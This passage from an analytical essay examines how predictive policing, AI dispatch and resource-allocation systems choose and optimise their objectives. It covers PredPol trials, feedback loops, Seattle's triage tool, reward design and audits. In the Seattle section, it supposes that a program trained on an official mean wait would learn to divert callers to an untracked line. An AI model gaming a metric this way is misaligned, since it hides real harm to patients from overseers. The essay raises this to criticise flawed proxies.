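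The comparison with earthquakes has a serious weakness. For earthquakes, "you have seismographs everywhere", according to a remark that *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes from an article by Haskins. The police, however, learn of a crime only if someone reports it or an officer comes across it.

### What the maps maximize

For each shift, the program marks the *k* squares with the highest expected rates. This is the same as choosing the set *K* that achieves

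$$\max_{K:\,|K| = k}\ \sum_{n \in K} \lambda_n(t)$$

In Los Angeles *k* was 20, so the square ranked 20th got a patrol and the square ranked 21st got none, even if their expected rates were almost identical.

The police department decides which crimes to include. In Los Angeles these were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which made up 55% of reported crime. All had equal weight, so a bag stolen from a parked car counted as much as a break-in at an occupied house. PredPol advised departments to leave out offences that depend on officers' discretion, such as drug crimes, but The Markup found nearly 9,600 predictions of drug offences in Piscataway, New Jersey.

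The objective counts unreported crimes only if an officer discovers them. It also gives no weight to the burden of being policed. An extra ambulance nearby is almost purely a benefit, but an extra patrol can both protect residents from burglary and lead to more of them being stopped and searched. A department using this objective would send officers to the same squares whether they helped a shopkeeper there or searched teenagers.

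The share of crime inside the squares is also a proxy for the crime that patrols prevent. Officers may deter car thieves in one square and have no effect in another with the same number of thefts. When a patrol prevents a burglary, the forecast looks wrong because the burglary never happened.

### The Los Angeles field trial

The best evidence from a real deployment comes from three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, the program and a crime analyst produced separate maps that looked alike. Officers received one of the two at random and did not know that there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days.

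Mohler and colleagues also tested accuracy on maps that officers had not received, in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The table shows the share of the chosen crimes that fell inside the marked squares.

| Area | Program | Analyst | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest division, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |

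The program clearly forecast recorded crime better than the analysts did, although at least nine crimes in ten still happened outside its squares.

The evidence that the program reduced crime is much weaker. Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols using its maps cut crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes a week in each division. They compared the number of crimes each day with the minutes officers had spent in the squares, but those minutes were not randomized. Officers went to the squares when they had spare time, and they had less of it on days with many calls. Days with more crime would therefore tend to have less patrolling even if the patrols prevented nothing.

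A safer comparison is between the days randomly assigned to the program's maps and those assigned to the analyst's. Foothill division had 346 crimes on 62 days with the program's maps and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. Southwest had 981 and 986, on 117 days each. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the program and 8.9 with the analyst. These differences are negligible, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and patrols using the analysts' maps may have prevented some crime too. A later paper that Mohler co-wrote reports an estimated 3.5% reduction with the analysts' maps and acknowledges that the data cannot show a larger reduction with the program's. Two of the trial's authors, including Mohler, had co-founded PredPol, and three more served on its board.

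### Arrests during the trial

In that later paper, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) mainly studied whether the program's maps changed whom officers arrested. The table adds up their figures for the three divisions, adjusted for North Hollywood's fewer program days.

| | Analyst's map | Program's map |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests | 5,470 | 5,325 |
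| Black / Latino share | 41% / 45% | 41% / 46% |
| Arrests inside marked squares | 169 | 326 |
| Black / Latino share | 49% / 40% | 56% / 34% |

The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, across the divisions or inside the squares. But arrests inside the squares nearly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher crime rate in the program's squares, since arrests per recorded crime did not rise. This explanation is reasonable, but people in those squares were still more exposed to arrest.

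The study compares the program with analysts who were also sending officers to hot spots, so it cannot show whether both methods were biased. It also has no data on stops or searches that did not end in arrest, which is a large gap because arrests make up only about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public.

### The Oakland simulation

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated a different use of the algorithm by feeding Oakland's police records of drug crime into the version that PredPol's creators had published. They compared the forecasts with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. According to The Markup, they found that PredPol would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates.

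Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used the same data in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. The data show how far police records can depart from estimated drug use. The area with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and a randomly chosen area had seven, but estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first area.

Drug use at home is an imperfect measure of the drug crime that police look for, since dealing often happens elsewhere. HRDAG, the research group behind the study, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. It adds that the danger of feedback doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. If officers find more crime where the algorithm sends them, it will send them there more often, even if the original records were representative.

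### How a feedback loop works

Ensign and colleagues analysed this feedback mathematically. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, and one officer visits one of them each day. The chance that the officer goes to A is A's share of all recorded crimes. The officer adds any crime they find to the record.

Suppose the old records show three crimes in A and one in B. The officer starts by visiting A three-quarters of the time, so on average three-quarters of the newly recorded crimes also come from A. These appear to confirm the old records, so the model never corrects its estimates, even though the districts are equal. Ensign and colleagues use a known result to show that A's long-run share of patrols is random, with a Beta(3, 1) distribution and an average of 75%. A gets more than half the patrols in seven runs out of eight, and more than 90% in about a quarter of runs. If the old records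 instead show 300 crimes in A and 100 in B, A's share almost always stays close to 75%.

Feedback tends to preserve an old imbalance between two districts with equal crime, but it becomes a runaway loop if the districts differ even slightly. For example, if an officer has an 11% chance of finding a crime in district A and a 10% chance in district B, A eventually gets every patrol.

This may take a very long time. If the two districts start with equal records and the model keeps all of them, A's share reaches 90% only after the records have grown billions of times over. Deleting old records speeds this up. When Ensign and colleagues deleted about 1% of the records each day in a simulation with Oakland data, patrols converged on one area within 1,000 days. PredPol also used only recent records, and it marked the top-ranked squares instead of drawing lots. If there were one officer and A had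 three times as many records as the other district, a strict ranking would send the officer to A every day from the start.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come even from places without patrols. The table gives A's long-run share of patrols in five cases. The last two use the paper's formula, with equal weight on officers' discoveries and residents' reports.

| Source of records | Crime in A and B | A's share of patrols | A's share of crime |
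|---|---|---|---|
| Officers only | Equal, old records 3 to 1 | 75% on average | 50% |
| Officers only | 11% and 10% chance per visit | 100% | 52% |
| Officers only | Oakland's two areas with most records | 100% | 57% |
| Officers and residents | The same two Oakland areas | 60% | 57% |
| Officers and residents, with A's residents reporting twice as often | Equal | 67% | 50% |

In the fourth case, reports from residents almost remove the error, assuming that residents report the same share of crimes everywhere. In the fifth case, that share differs between areas.

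Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction for crimes that officers discover themselves. If an officer spends 90% of days in A, the department would discard 90% of the crimes the officer finds there before updating the model. The correction worked in their simulations, but they warned that it might fail if reporting rates did not reflect true crime rates.

### Are victims' reports a fair guide?

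Brantingham and colleagues point out that most place-based systems forecast crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, rather than drug arrests. This is a strong reply to the Oakland simulation. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene about 6%. If only 6% of the records came from officers, the error in the table's fourth case would fall below one percentage point.

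Crime reporting can still be unequal. The same paper describes research in Kensington, where middle-class residents were more likely to report crimes and the police were more likely to accept their complaints. Police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report at all. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews other research, which found that people who see the police as fair are more willing to report crime. One study linked neighbourhood poverty to less willingness to report, but a later analysis found this only among men.

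The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) cites contrary evidence from a 2019 federal report, in which only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police, and white victims were less likely to have done so than Black or Hispanic victims. Police who rely on a map of reported crime could therefore send too many patrols to some minority neighbourhoods and too few to others where people distrust them. Patrols may also lead residents to report more crimes, which would restore part of the feedback loop.

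Simulations rarely capture these differences. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) uses data from Baltimore, treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, and applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood. Its researchers expect that longer simulations could reverse the direction of the bias.

The best argument for concentrating patrols is that the victims of crime are often poor themselves. In an experiment in Philadelphia that Mohler and colleagues cite, officers patrolled hot spots on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and these areas had 23% fewer crimes than similar ones. Studies suggest that such patrols do not push all the crime elsewhere. The residents of Chicago's West Side who sued over slow police responses wanted more protection.

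This evidence supports patrolling hot spots, but it does not show that a department needs a forecasting program to find them. The patrols in Philadelphia were also far more intensive than those in Los Angeles, where officers patrolled each square for about half an hour a day. What officers do in hot spots also matters. The Markup cites a study that found hot-spot policing in New York had lowered the educational performance of Black boys from the targeted neighbourhoods.

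### PredPol in 38 places

For a 2021 investigation, journalists at The Markup analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had delivered for 38 US cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. They had found the data on an unsecured server. In each jurisdiction, they compared the 5% of census areas with the most predictions to the jurisdiction as a whole. The Black share of the population was higher in the most-targeted areas in 25 of the 38 jurisdictions, the Latino share in 21 and the white share in only eight. The share of low-income households was higher in 27.

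The program made an unusually large number of predictions for some places. In Jacksonville, Texas, it forecast 3,276 assaults at one public housing complex in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said that the department had set up too many shifts and that this produced repeat predictions.

The Markup compared predictions with population, not crime, so its results do not show that the forecasts were wrong. The company's chief executive said the targeted areas got more predictions because their residents reported more crime. That may be true, but it does not resolve the concern about unequal reporting or the burden on residents.

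The investigation also could not establish what officers did with the forecasts. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the targeted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day. One explanation is that many officers ignored the forecasts. Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions, 11 said they no longer used the program.

For its 2023 study, The Markup tested the program's accuracy in Plainfield, New Jersey, where police had bought it but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols, so patrols were unlikely to have affected the results. Only 0.6% of the predictions of robbery or aggravated assault and 0.1% of the predictions of burglary matched a reported crime.

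These figures give the share of predictions that came true, while the Los Angeles trial reported the share of crimes that fell inside the predicted squares. By the trial's measure, Plainfield's forecasts covered 34 of 336 crimes, or 10%. Few predictions came true in the trial's Southwest division either, where only about 1% of the program's squares contained a crime during the shift. Serious crime is so rare in any one block on any one shift that even a useful forecast will usually be wrong. The Markup judged the program only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but it did not calculate how many crimes random squares would have covered.

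### A penalty for unequal patrols

In 2018 a team that included PredPol's two founders proposed a way to make patrols more equal. Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, define $p_m$ as the share of racial group *m* living in a marked square on an average day. They then fit the model by maximizing

$$L - \chi \sum_{m > m'} (p_m - p_{m'})^2$$

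where *L* measures how well the model fits past crimes. The trade-off parameter $\chi$ sets how much accuracy the department gives up for more equal patrols. At zero, the model considers only accuracy. To apply the penalty, the model needs data on the racial make-up of each square, although PredPol had defended its own program by saying that it used no data on race.

The team tested the method on past data from Indianapolis, fitting the model to crimes from 2012 and marking 50 squares for each day of 2013. Without the penalty, Hispanic residents would have received two to four times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. With the penalty, patrol per person was close to equal for robbery and car theft, but for assault and burglary it was still 20–35% higher for Black and Hispanic residents than for white residents.

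The fairness penalty made the model much less accurate. Depending on the type of crime, the accuracy index was 30–250% higher without it. If the original model's forecasts covered 10% of crimes, the fairer model's would cover between about 3% and 8%. The fairer model still did at least six times as well as choosing squares at random.

The test used only one value of $\chi$ besides zero. In New York's fire model, a small departure from equal travel times achieved most of the possible gain in efficiency. Something similar might be true here, but a city would need results for several values of $\chi$ to find out.

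Equal patrol per resident may also be the wrong aim. If one group suffers twice as many burglaries per resident as another, equal patrols give it half as much patrol per burglary. The researchers themselves warned that the penalty made sense if biased arrests had inflated the records, but not if minority residents really were victims more often. The accuracy index cannot show which is true, because it uses the same records.

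PredPol did not adopt the change. Its chief executive told The Markup that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The company's police customers had no chance to make the choice themselves. The chief executive said the company had not given them the study, because it was independent academic work.

### Police forecasting in 2026

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the maker of the ShotSpotter gunshot detection system, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to a similar product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the code for Geolitica's forecasts.

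Patrol forecasting continued in the United States after PredPol ended, but it is unclear how many departments still use it in 2026. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, calls predictive policing one of the most debated strategies in its series. Some newer systems select people instead of places. According to a September 2026 report by 404 Media, covered on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

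The extent of patrol forecasting in the UK is also unclear. *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (Computer Weekly, 2026) describes tools under development with the software company Palantir that would let investigators use AI to analyse mobile phone data. The tools are for investigations, not for planning patrols. The government is also interested in forecasting police workload, and in July 2026 the Home Office published *The predictors of police demand* (2026), a review of the evidence for England and Wales.

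## AI dispatch and objectives that are learned or generated

Crime forecasts influence where officers go between calls, while newer AI tools affect the response to a call, including whether an ambulance comes at once, which one goes and which hospital receives the patient. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, so the share using it daily is smaller. The 740 staff in the survey thought AI should start with routine jobs, such as transcribing and translating calls.

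The table separates tools in use from plans and research. Its sources are Columbia University's *Columbia and FDNY Work to Improve Emergency Response Across NYC* (2026), Beekman's *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026), and Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

| System | Status | Stated objective |
|---|---|---|
| New York: ambulance routing and choice of hospital | In use | Shorter journeys to hospital, balanced demand between hospitals |
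| New York: new dispatch tools | Planned | More effective assignment of resources |
| New York: "digital shadow" simulation | Five-year project begun in 2025 | Testing changes before they reach the street |
| Seattle: prompts during medical calls | In use since December 2023 | More consistent choice of calls for a nurse line |
| Westcomm, Massachusetts: AI for non-emergency calls | Phased introduction announced in August 2026 | Handling non-emergency calls, with multilingual support |
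| Learned ambulance dispatch | Research | Lowest mean response time |

New York's fire department (FDNY) has worked with Columbia University since 2019, and the two announced the next phase of their work in May 2026. Columbia credits routing changes made in December 2020 with cutting the journey to hospital by 1 minute 24 seconds for about one ambulance response in ten, or about 8 seconds averaged over all responses. Later tools directed patients to hospitals with spare capacity. This can conflict with shortening journeys, because taking a patient past a crowded hospital helps the people waiting there but lengthens that patient's journey. The announcement does not address whether, for the planned dispatch tools, a faster citywide average would justify slower service in some neighbourhoods.

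The digital shadow is a simulation of the city's ambulance system. According to *Every Second Counts* (Bathurst, 2025), the department wants one because dispatchers typically send the nearest available ambulance, which can leave a neighbourhood without cover minutes later. Audrey Olivier, an engineer on the project, says that "averages hide the risks that matter most" and wants the simulation to include the rare cases in which an ambulance takes far too long.

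### Seattle's diverted calls

Seattle's ordinary dispatch software recommends which types of unit to send, based on the caller's problem and location, according to Garcia (2022), in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*. A newer tool the city uses, from the Danish company Corti, helps dispatchers decide whether to send an ambulance immediately. It listens to every 911 medical call and prompts the dispatcher when it detects one that might suit a nurse line. Nurses there can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment or order an ambulance. Dispatchers can ignore the prompts without penalty.

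The Fire Department wanted its dispatchers to use the nurse line more consistently. Beekman reports that they did not, but that calls sent to the line rose by 32%. Corti had announced a 50% rise. The tool therefore missed its stated objective but changed the service that many callers received. The change may have helped patients by freeing ambulances for sicker people, but in May 2026 the department had no outcome figures to share. In September, officials said that the University of Washington was evaluating the program.

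Any evaluation will have to deal with a gap in the records, because since 2022 the city has exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from its time standards and from tracking, as Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. In 2022, before the AI prompts began, a 71-year-old woman waited more than ten hours for one of these ambulances. Her estate alleged in a lawsuit that she died without receiving care.

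An exemption like this can make a service look better as it diverts more people. Suppose 80 callers wait 8 minutes each and 20 wait 20 minutes each, for a mean of 10.4 minutes. If dispatchers transfer those 20 callers to a line where nobody records the wait, the official mean falls to 8 minutes, even if the 20 now wait for hours. Nobody has shown that Seattle diverts calls for this reason, but a program trained to reduce the official mean would learn to divert calls this way.

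### A reward written by hand

An AI system can get its objective from a formula that a programmer writes, from past decisions, from people's stated preferences or from an instruction in ordinary language. The formula is closest to the older models. In reinforcement learning, a program makes decisions in a simulation, receives a score called a reward after each one, and gradually adjusts its policy to raise the total. If the reward for each call *c* is minus its response time $T_c$, the program looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

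$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[-\sum_c T_c\Big]$$

The aim is still the lowest average, but it now applies to thousands of small decisions instead of a few station sites. In the earlier example, two towns are 20 minutes apart, with 90% of calls from A and 10% from B. Each town now has its own ambulance, and A's is busy 40% of the time. The program decides whether B's ambulance should move to A while A's crew is out. For simplicity, the example ignores the time B's ambulance spends moving or on calls.

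| While A's crew is out, B's ambulance | Mean wait in A | Mean wait in B | Mean wait, all callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in B | 8 min | 0 min | 7.2 min |
| Moves to A half the time | 4 min | 4 min | 4.0 min |
| Always moves to A | 0 min | 8 min | 0.8 min |

The program learns to move B's ambulance every time. A county board might well approve, since nine callers gain for each one who loses. But the board may never consider the choice, because the map of stations still shows an ambulance in each town and the citywide average has improved greatly.

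Researchers have mostly trained ambulance systems on this kind of reward. *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) minimized mean response time, and its policy beat the rule of sending the closest ambulance in numerical experiments. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) uses the same objective for a system that also decides where crews go after each job. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing* (2024) tested a system for stationing responders in Nashville and Seattle, again measuring average response time. The researchers assumed that Seattle had about 25 responders because they could find no public figure.

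*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch* (2024) compares average police response times for two groups of residents. Response times differed between the groups in every setting, and the gap was especially large when the program optimized without regard to fairness. A version trained for fairness had a smaller gap and still responded faster overall than a conventional rule of thumb. *Fairness over time in dynamic resource allocation with an application in Healthcare* (2021) proposes relocating ambulances so that the same people are not always at a disadvantage.

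Programmers can also write priorities as weights or as a ranked list. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) found that both forms can create disparities between groups when resources are scarce. Suppose two groups each make 20 requests, and a ranked list puts the first group ahead. If the city can meet 30 requests, it meets all 20 from the first group and ten from the second. If the city cuts its capacity to 20, the same rule still gives the first group all 20 and leaves the second with none.

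### Copying past dispatchers

A program can also learn by imitation. The programmer collects records of past calls, with what the dispatcher knew, $x_c$, and what the dispatcher did, $a_c$. The program then looks for the policy that makes those decisions most probable:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_c \log \pi(a_c \mid x_c)$$

This formula leaves out how the patients fared. Suppose callers in two districts are equally ill, but dispatchers sent an ambulance at once to 60% of callers in the first district and only 45% in the second, because crews there were often unavailable. A program that learns the records perfectly will estimate probabilities of 60% and 45%. If it then recommends whichever decision is more likely, it will recommend an immediate ambulance for everyone in the first district and nobody in the second. This turns a modest gap caused by a staff shortage into an absolute rule, which may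 persist after the city hires more crews.

Deleting the district's name from the data may not help, because the caller's location or way of speaking can reveal it. Testing how often the program agrees with dispatchers will not expose the problem, because the test treats their past decisions as correct. If the program's recommendations then enter the training data, they create a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing.

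This risk is relevant to Seattle, where the 2019 agreement with Corti described an application that "trains itself by listening to actual calls". If the nurse-line prompts were learned from dispatchers' earlier transfers, they would reproduce those dispatchers' views about who could safely wait. A city technology officer warned the Fire Department in 2019 that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). She also recommended planning to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that her recommendations apparently led to almost no action. The department could have tested the prompts for these biases before using them, though her warning does not prove that the prompts are biased.

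Imitation can still be useful because experienced dispatchers notice things that no one has written into a formula, and a program that copies them may preserve some of that judgement. It also preserves the effects of shortages and old policies, which the records do not distinguish from the dispatchers' judgement.

### Learning from people's preferences

To avoid copying old decisions, a city could ask people what they want. A common method shows people two plans, *X* and *Y*, asks which they prefer, and fits a score *r* to their answers:

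$$P(X \text{ preferred to } Y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(X)-r(Y))}}$$

Suppose *X* has the lower average wait and *Y* has the shorter maximum wait. If 70% of people prefer *X*, the fitted scores differ by about 0.85. A program that maximizes the score will choose *X*, just as it would if everyone had preferred *X*. Someone who sees only the final scores cannot tell whether the other 30% were scattered individuals or included nearly everyone in one rural town.

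The survey questions also limit which preferences people can express. If they show only average waits, people cannot express concern about the longest one. The results also depend on who participates. The East Lansing fire equations, an early form of preference learning, reflected only the views of city and fire department staff. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), on sorting complaints to New York's city government, tries to widen participation by involving affected residents in designing the reward.

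*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows how a program can learn the majority's answers without learning the range of opinion. The researchers trained two language models on 150 people's judgements about fair shares. One model improved on some questions, mainly by giving the most common human answer whether or not the division was fair. The other model's accuracy fell by more than 40% on questions about swapping shares. The researchers attribute the results to the small amount of data, so a larger survey might work better.

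### An instruction to a language model

An official could also tell a language model what to prioritize and let it write the reward. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends recorded health messages to mothers. Health workers can phone only some of the mothers to encourage them to listen. In each simulation, a program chose 210 of 2,100 women to call each week for 12 weeks, based on a reward for each woman who was listening regularly.

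In an example adapted from Verma and colleagues, a language model could reasonably turn the instruction "prioritize low-income and older women" into either a formula that multiplies the two conditions or one that adds them.

| Woman who listens regularly | Reward if multiplied | Reward if added |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income and older | 1 | 2 |
| Low-income only | 0 | 1 |
| Older only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

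The first formula gives no weight to a poor young woman. Both formulas give no weight to anyone outside the two groups, so a request to prioritize those groups has become an instruction to ignore everyone else. The official sees a sensible sentence and a working program, and may never read the line of code that contains the formula.

Because of correlations, an instruction can also have unexpected effects on groups it does not mention. In one of the experiments, an instruction to prioritize low-income women reduced the benefit to highly educated women.

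Verma and colleagues therefore built a "social choice language model", which separates writing reward formulas from choosing among them. The language model writes four candidate formulas in each of five rounds. A separate component, the adjudicator, scores all 20 on each part of the instruction, either by simulating the results or by asking a language model for a rating. The user chooses the rule that combines the scores. Suppose three candidates score 10 and 1, 6 and 3, and 4 and 4 for the two priority groups. A rule that maximizes the sum selects the first candidate, one that maximizes the product (the Nash rule) selects the second, and one that maximizes the lower score selects the third.

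The table shows results from the charity's data. The first column of figures adds up the percentage gains for the groups named in the instruction. The second measures how far benefits shifted along characteristics not named in the instruction, so lower is better.

| Who chooses the formula | Gain for named groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| Language model, told to avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.28 |
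| Adjudicator | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| Adjudicator, with side effects scored | 15.4% | 0.10 |

Adding a request to the prompt barely reduced the side effects and eliminated the gain, while scoring the side effects explicitly cut them by about two-thirds. This is good evidence for keeping the choice outside the language model, though the researchers had to invent the data on how much a phone call helps, and they used a 2024 model. They also proved that if the scores are off by no more than about 10%, the chosen formula is at most 19% worse than the best candidate by the user's own rule, but this guarantee does not cover groups left out of the scoring.

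### When language models divide the resources themselves

Without an explicit rule, a language model's choices depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models and found that they favoured total welfare unless told to ensure fairness. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about most of the 20 models they tested. Each model repeatedly assigned paid work, which consisted of answering questions, to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. The researchers measured equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, efficiency as correct answers relative to cost, and overall performance as the product of the two.

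| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had least work | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: those with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Both simple rules beat every model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20. Shi and colleagues describe most of the models as utilitarian, but the figures only partly support this, because the models sacrificed a great deal of equality without coming close to the efficiency of a simple rule. Multiplying the two measures is also a value choice, and a different formula would change the ranking. The models' priorities were also unstable. Limiting the length of their answers shifted their allocations towards efficiency, while threats and temptations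 in the prompt made the allocations more equal.

Language models can look much stricter about fairness when they are the recipients. Han and colleagues had people and models judge their own share of ten items divided among four pirates, asking either whether the share was acceptable or whether they would swap with another pirate. The researchers counted a refusal to swap as a judgement that the share was fair. People judged 73% of shares fair when asked about acceptability and 31% when offered a swap. For the model DeepSeek-R1, the figure rose from 25% to 46%. These figures partly compare different things, because someone can want a better share without finding their own unfair. That supports the researchers' main warning that a system can acquire a standard of fairness from the way someone frames its task.

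In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) tested language models on a task closer to a city's work, distributing 1,000 lead-testing kits in each of three US cities. The average accuracy was 0.46 and the best result was 0.66. Accuracy here means agreement with a priority score that the researchers designed, which combines lead levels, untested children and reliance on public health insurance. Some models overlooked West Englewood, which had one of the highest rates of elevated lead levels in Chicago, and many cited outdated data. Newer models may well find better data, but a model with perfect information could still disagree with the score because it gave the three factors different weights.

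### Generating options to compare

AI can also make trade-offs easier to see. With Rider's fire model, a chief could try one value of the trade-off parameter at a time. A planning team could now have a language model draft dozens of objectives, simulate each one, and show the results for every neighbourhood. In the two-ambulance example, a county board would then see all three policies, including the one that gives both towns the same wait, instead of a single recommended plan.

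*Scaling the Queue* maps Pareto frontiers that include both fair coverage and the number of complaints processed. *OPTIC-ER* (Tonwe, 2025) describes an emergency response system for African communities that also maps persistently underserved areas. New York's digital shadow could do something similar for ambulances and show the longest waits as well as the average.

A plain-language instruction may also help, because residents can debate "prioritize older people in rural areas" more easily than a coefficient. They would also need to see the formula the model wrote and its simulated effects to have an informed debate.

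The comparison is only as good as the simulation and the list of goals. Bathurst points out that ambulance records reflect the policies in force when crews made them, so predictions about a very different policy are less certain. Olivier wants the models to show how certain their results are. Even a careful simulation cannot recover data that nobody recorded. Seattle's present data, for example, do not include the waits for ambulances ordered through the nurse line, so if the city used those data to compare ways of sorting calls, the results would omit those waits.

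## Auditing the objective, the proxy and the data

An outside auditor could find a fault like the missing waits in Seattle's records without reading any code. The auditor needs the plan, the data behind it and some record of what happened to people. With these, the auditor can check whether the proxy tracks harm, who gains and who loses, whether the demand records match need, and how far the plan would change under a different objective.

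### Does the proxy track harm?

New York's fire analysts relied on travel time without knowing how much difference a minute made. RAND published initial findings on that question in 1977, after most of the closures. The analysts used records of 115,000 structural fires from 1968 to 1970 and called a fire serious if it destroyed more than 15% of the building's contents. They estimated the share of fires that were already serious when the dispatcher sent help and when the first company arrived, then compared those shares with the distance the company had travelled.

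Between 3% and 7% of fires were serious at dispatch. The share that were serious on arrival rose with distance in nine of the ten cases examined, as the proxy implies. In frame and other non-fireproof buildings, the share typically rose by about 5% per mile. This seems to be a relative increase, so if 50 of every 1,000 fires are serious when the company comes from next door, 52 or 53 are serious when it comes from a mile away. At 1.7 minutes per extra mile, a minute's delay adds about 3% to the number of serious fires.

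The effect is small. If a closure adds a fifth of a mile to the drive to 1,000 such fires a year, the estimate implies one more serious fire every two years. But the estimate covers only the state of the building when the first company arrives. It leaves out deaths, extra work for neighbouring crews, and fire damage while the first crew waits for a second. Districts with long drives also have different buildings and residents, so distance may not be the only cause of the difference.

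How people reported a fire seems to have mattered as much as about two miles of driving. For comparable buildings at the same time of day, the share of fires already serious at dispatch was about 10% smaller when someone telephoned than when someone used a street alarm box. One likely reason is that people with a telephone nearby called sooner. A department that measures only response time misses the delay in raising the alarm, because the measurement starts afterward.

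The value of a minute also differs greatly between services. On the Ontario survival curve, arriving after 8 minutes instead of 5 halves a cardiac arrest patient's chance of survival. By RAND's estimate, the same three-minute delay would add about 9% to the number of serious fires. A city that sends fire crews to both kinds of emergency should not give a minute the same weight in each.

### Who gains and who loses?

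An auditor has to divide residents into groups to find out who waits longest. In *Emergency Equity*, Newton, Kumara and Griffin (2021) grouped San Francisco's ZIP codes by median income. They measured response time, from the dispatch of the first unit to its arrival, for 227,265 fire department calls from 2003 to 2021.

| Median income of ZIP code | Response within 5 minutes | Call within 0.4 miles of a fire station | Medical call within 1 mile of an emergency room |
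|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000–50,000 | 49% | 44% | 10% |
| $50,000–75,000 | 56% | 54% | 71% |
| $75,000–100,000 | 62% | 72% | 93% |
| $100,000–200,000 | 55% | 62% | 78% |

The poorest areas did worst on every measure. The gap in access to emergency rooms is very large, but the gap in response times is much smaller, and service does not improve steadily with income. Newton and colleagues did not control for other factors that might explain the differences. They report that their statistical model fits almost perfectly, but this is not evidence for their conclusions, because a model with a separate term for each income group will always reproduce the group percentages.

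One ZIP code in the southeast of the city, 94124, shows why an auditor needs recorded times as well as a map. Its 15,104 calls were an average of 0.39 miles from the nearest station, almost the same as the city average of 0.38. Yet the average response took 5 minutes 55 seconds, 28 seconds longer than the city average. Distance to the nearest station does not explain the delay, but busy crews, traffic or the street layout might.

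Chung, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Access to Emergency Services*, used a map to calculate the driving time at the speed limit from every street junction in New York to the nearest fire station, ambulance station, police station and emergency room. They counted residents as well served if at least three of the four were within four minutes. By this standard, 95% of New Yorkers were well served, but only 53% of people on Staten Island were. The station rates in the table come from the study's figures for stations, residents and land area, excluding parks and water.

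| Borough | Well-served residents | Fire stations per square mile | Fire stations per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 99% | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Bronx | 98% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Brooklyn | 98% | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Queens | 95% | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Staten Island | 53% | 0.5 | 4.6 |

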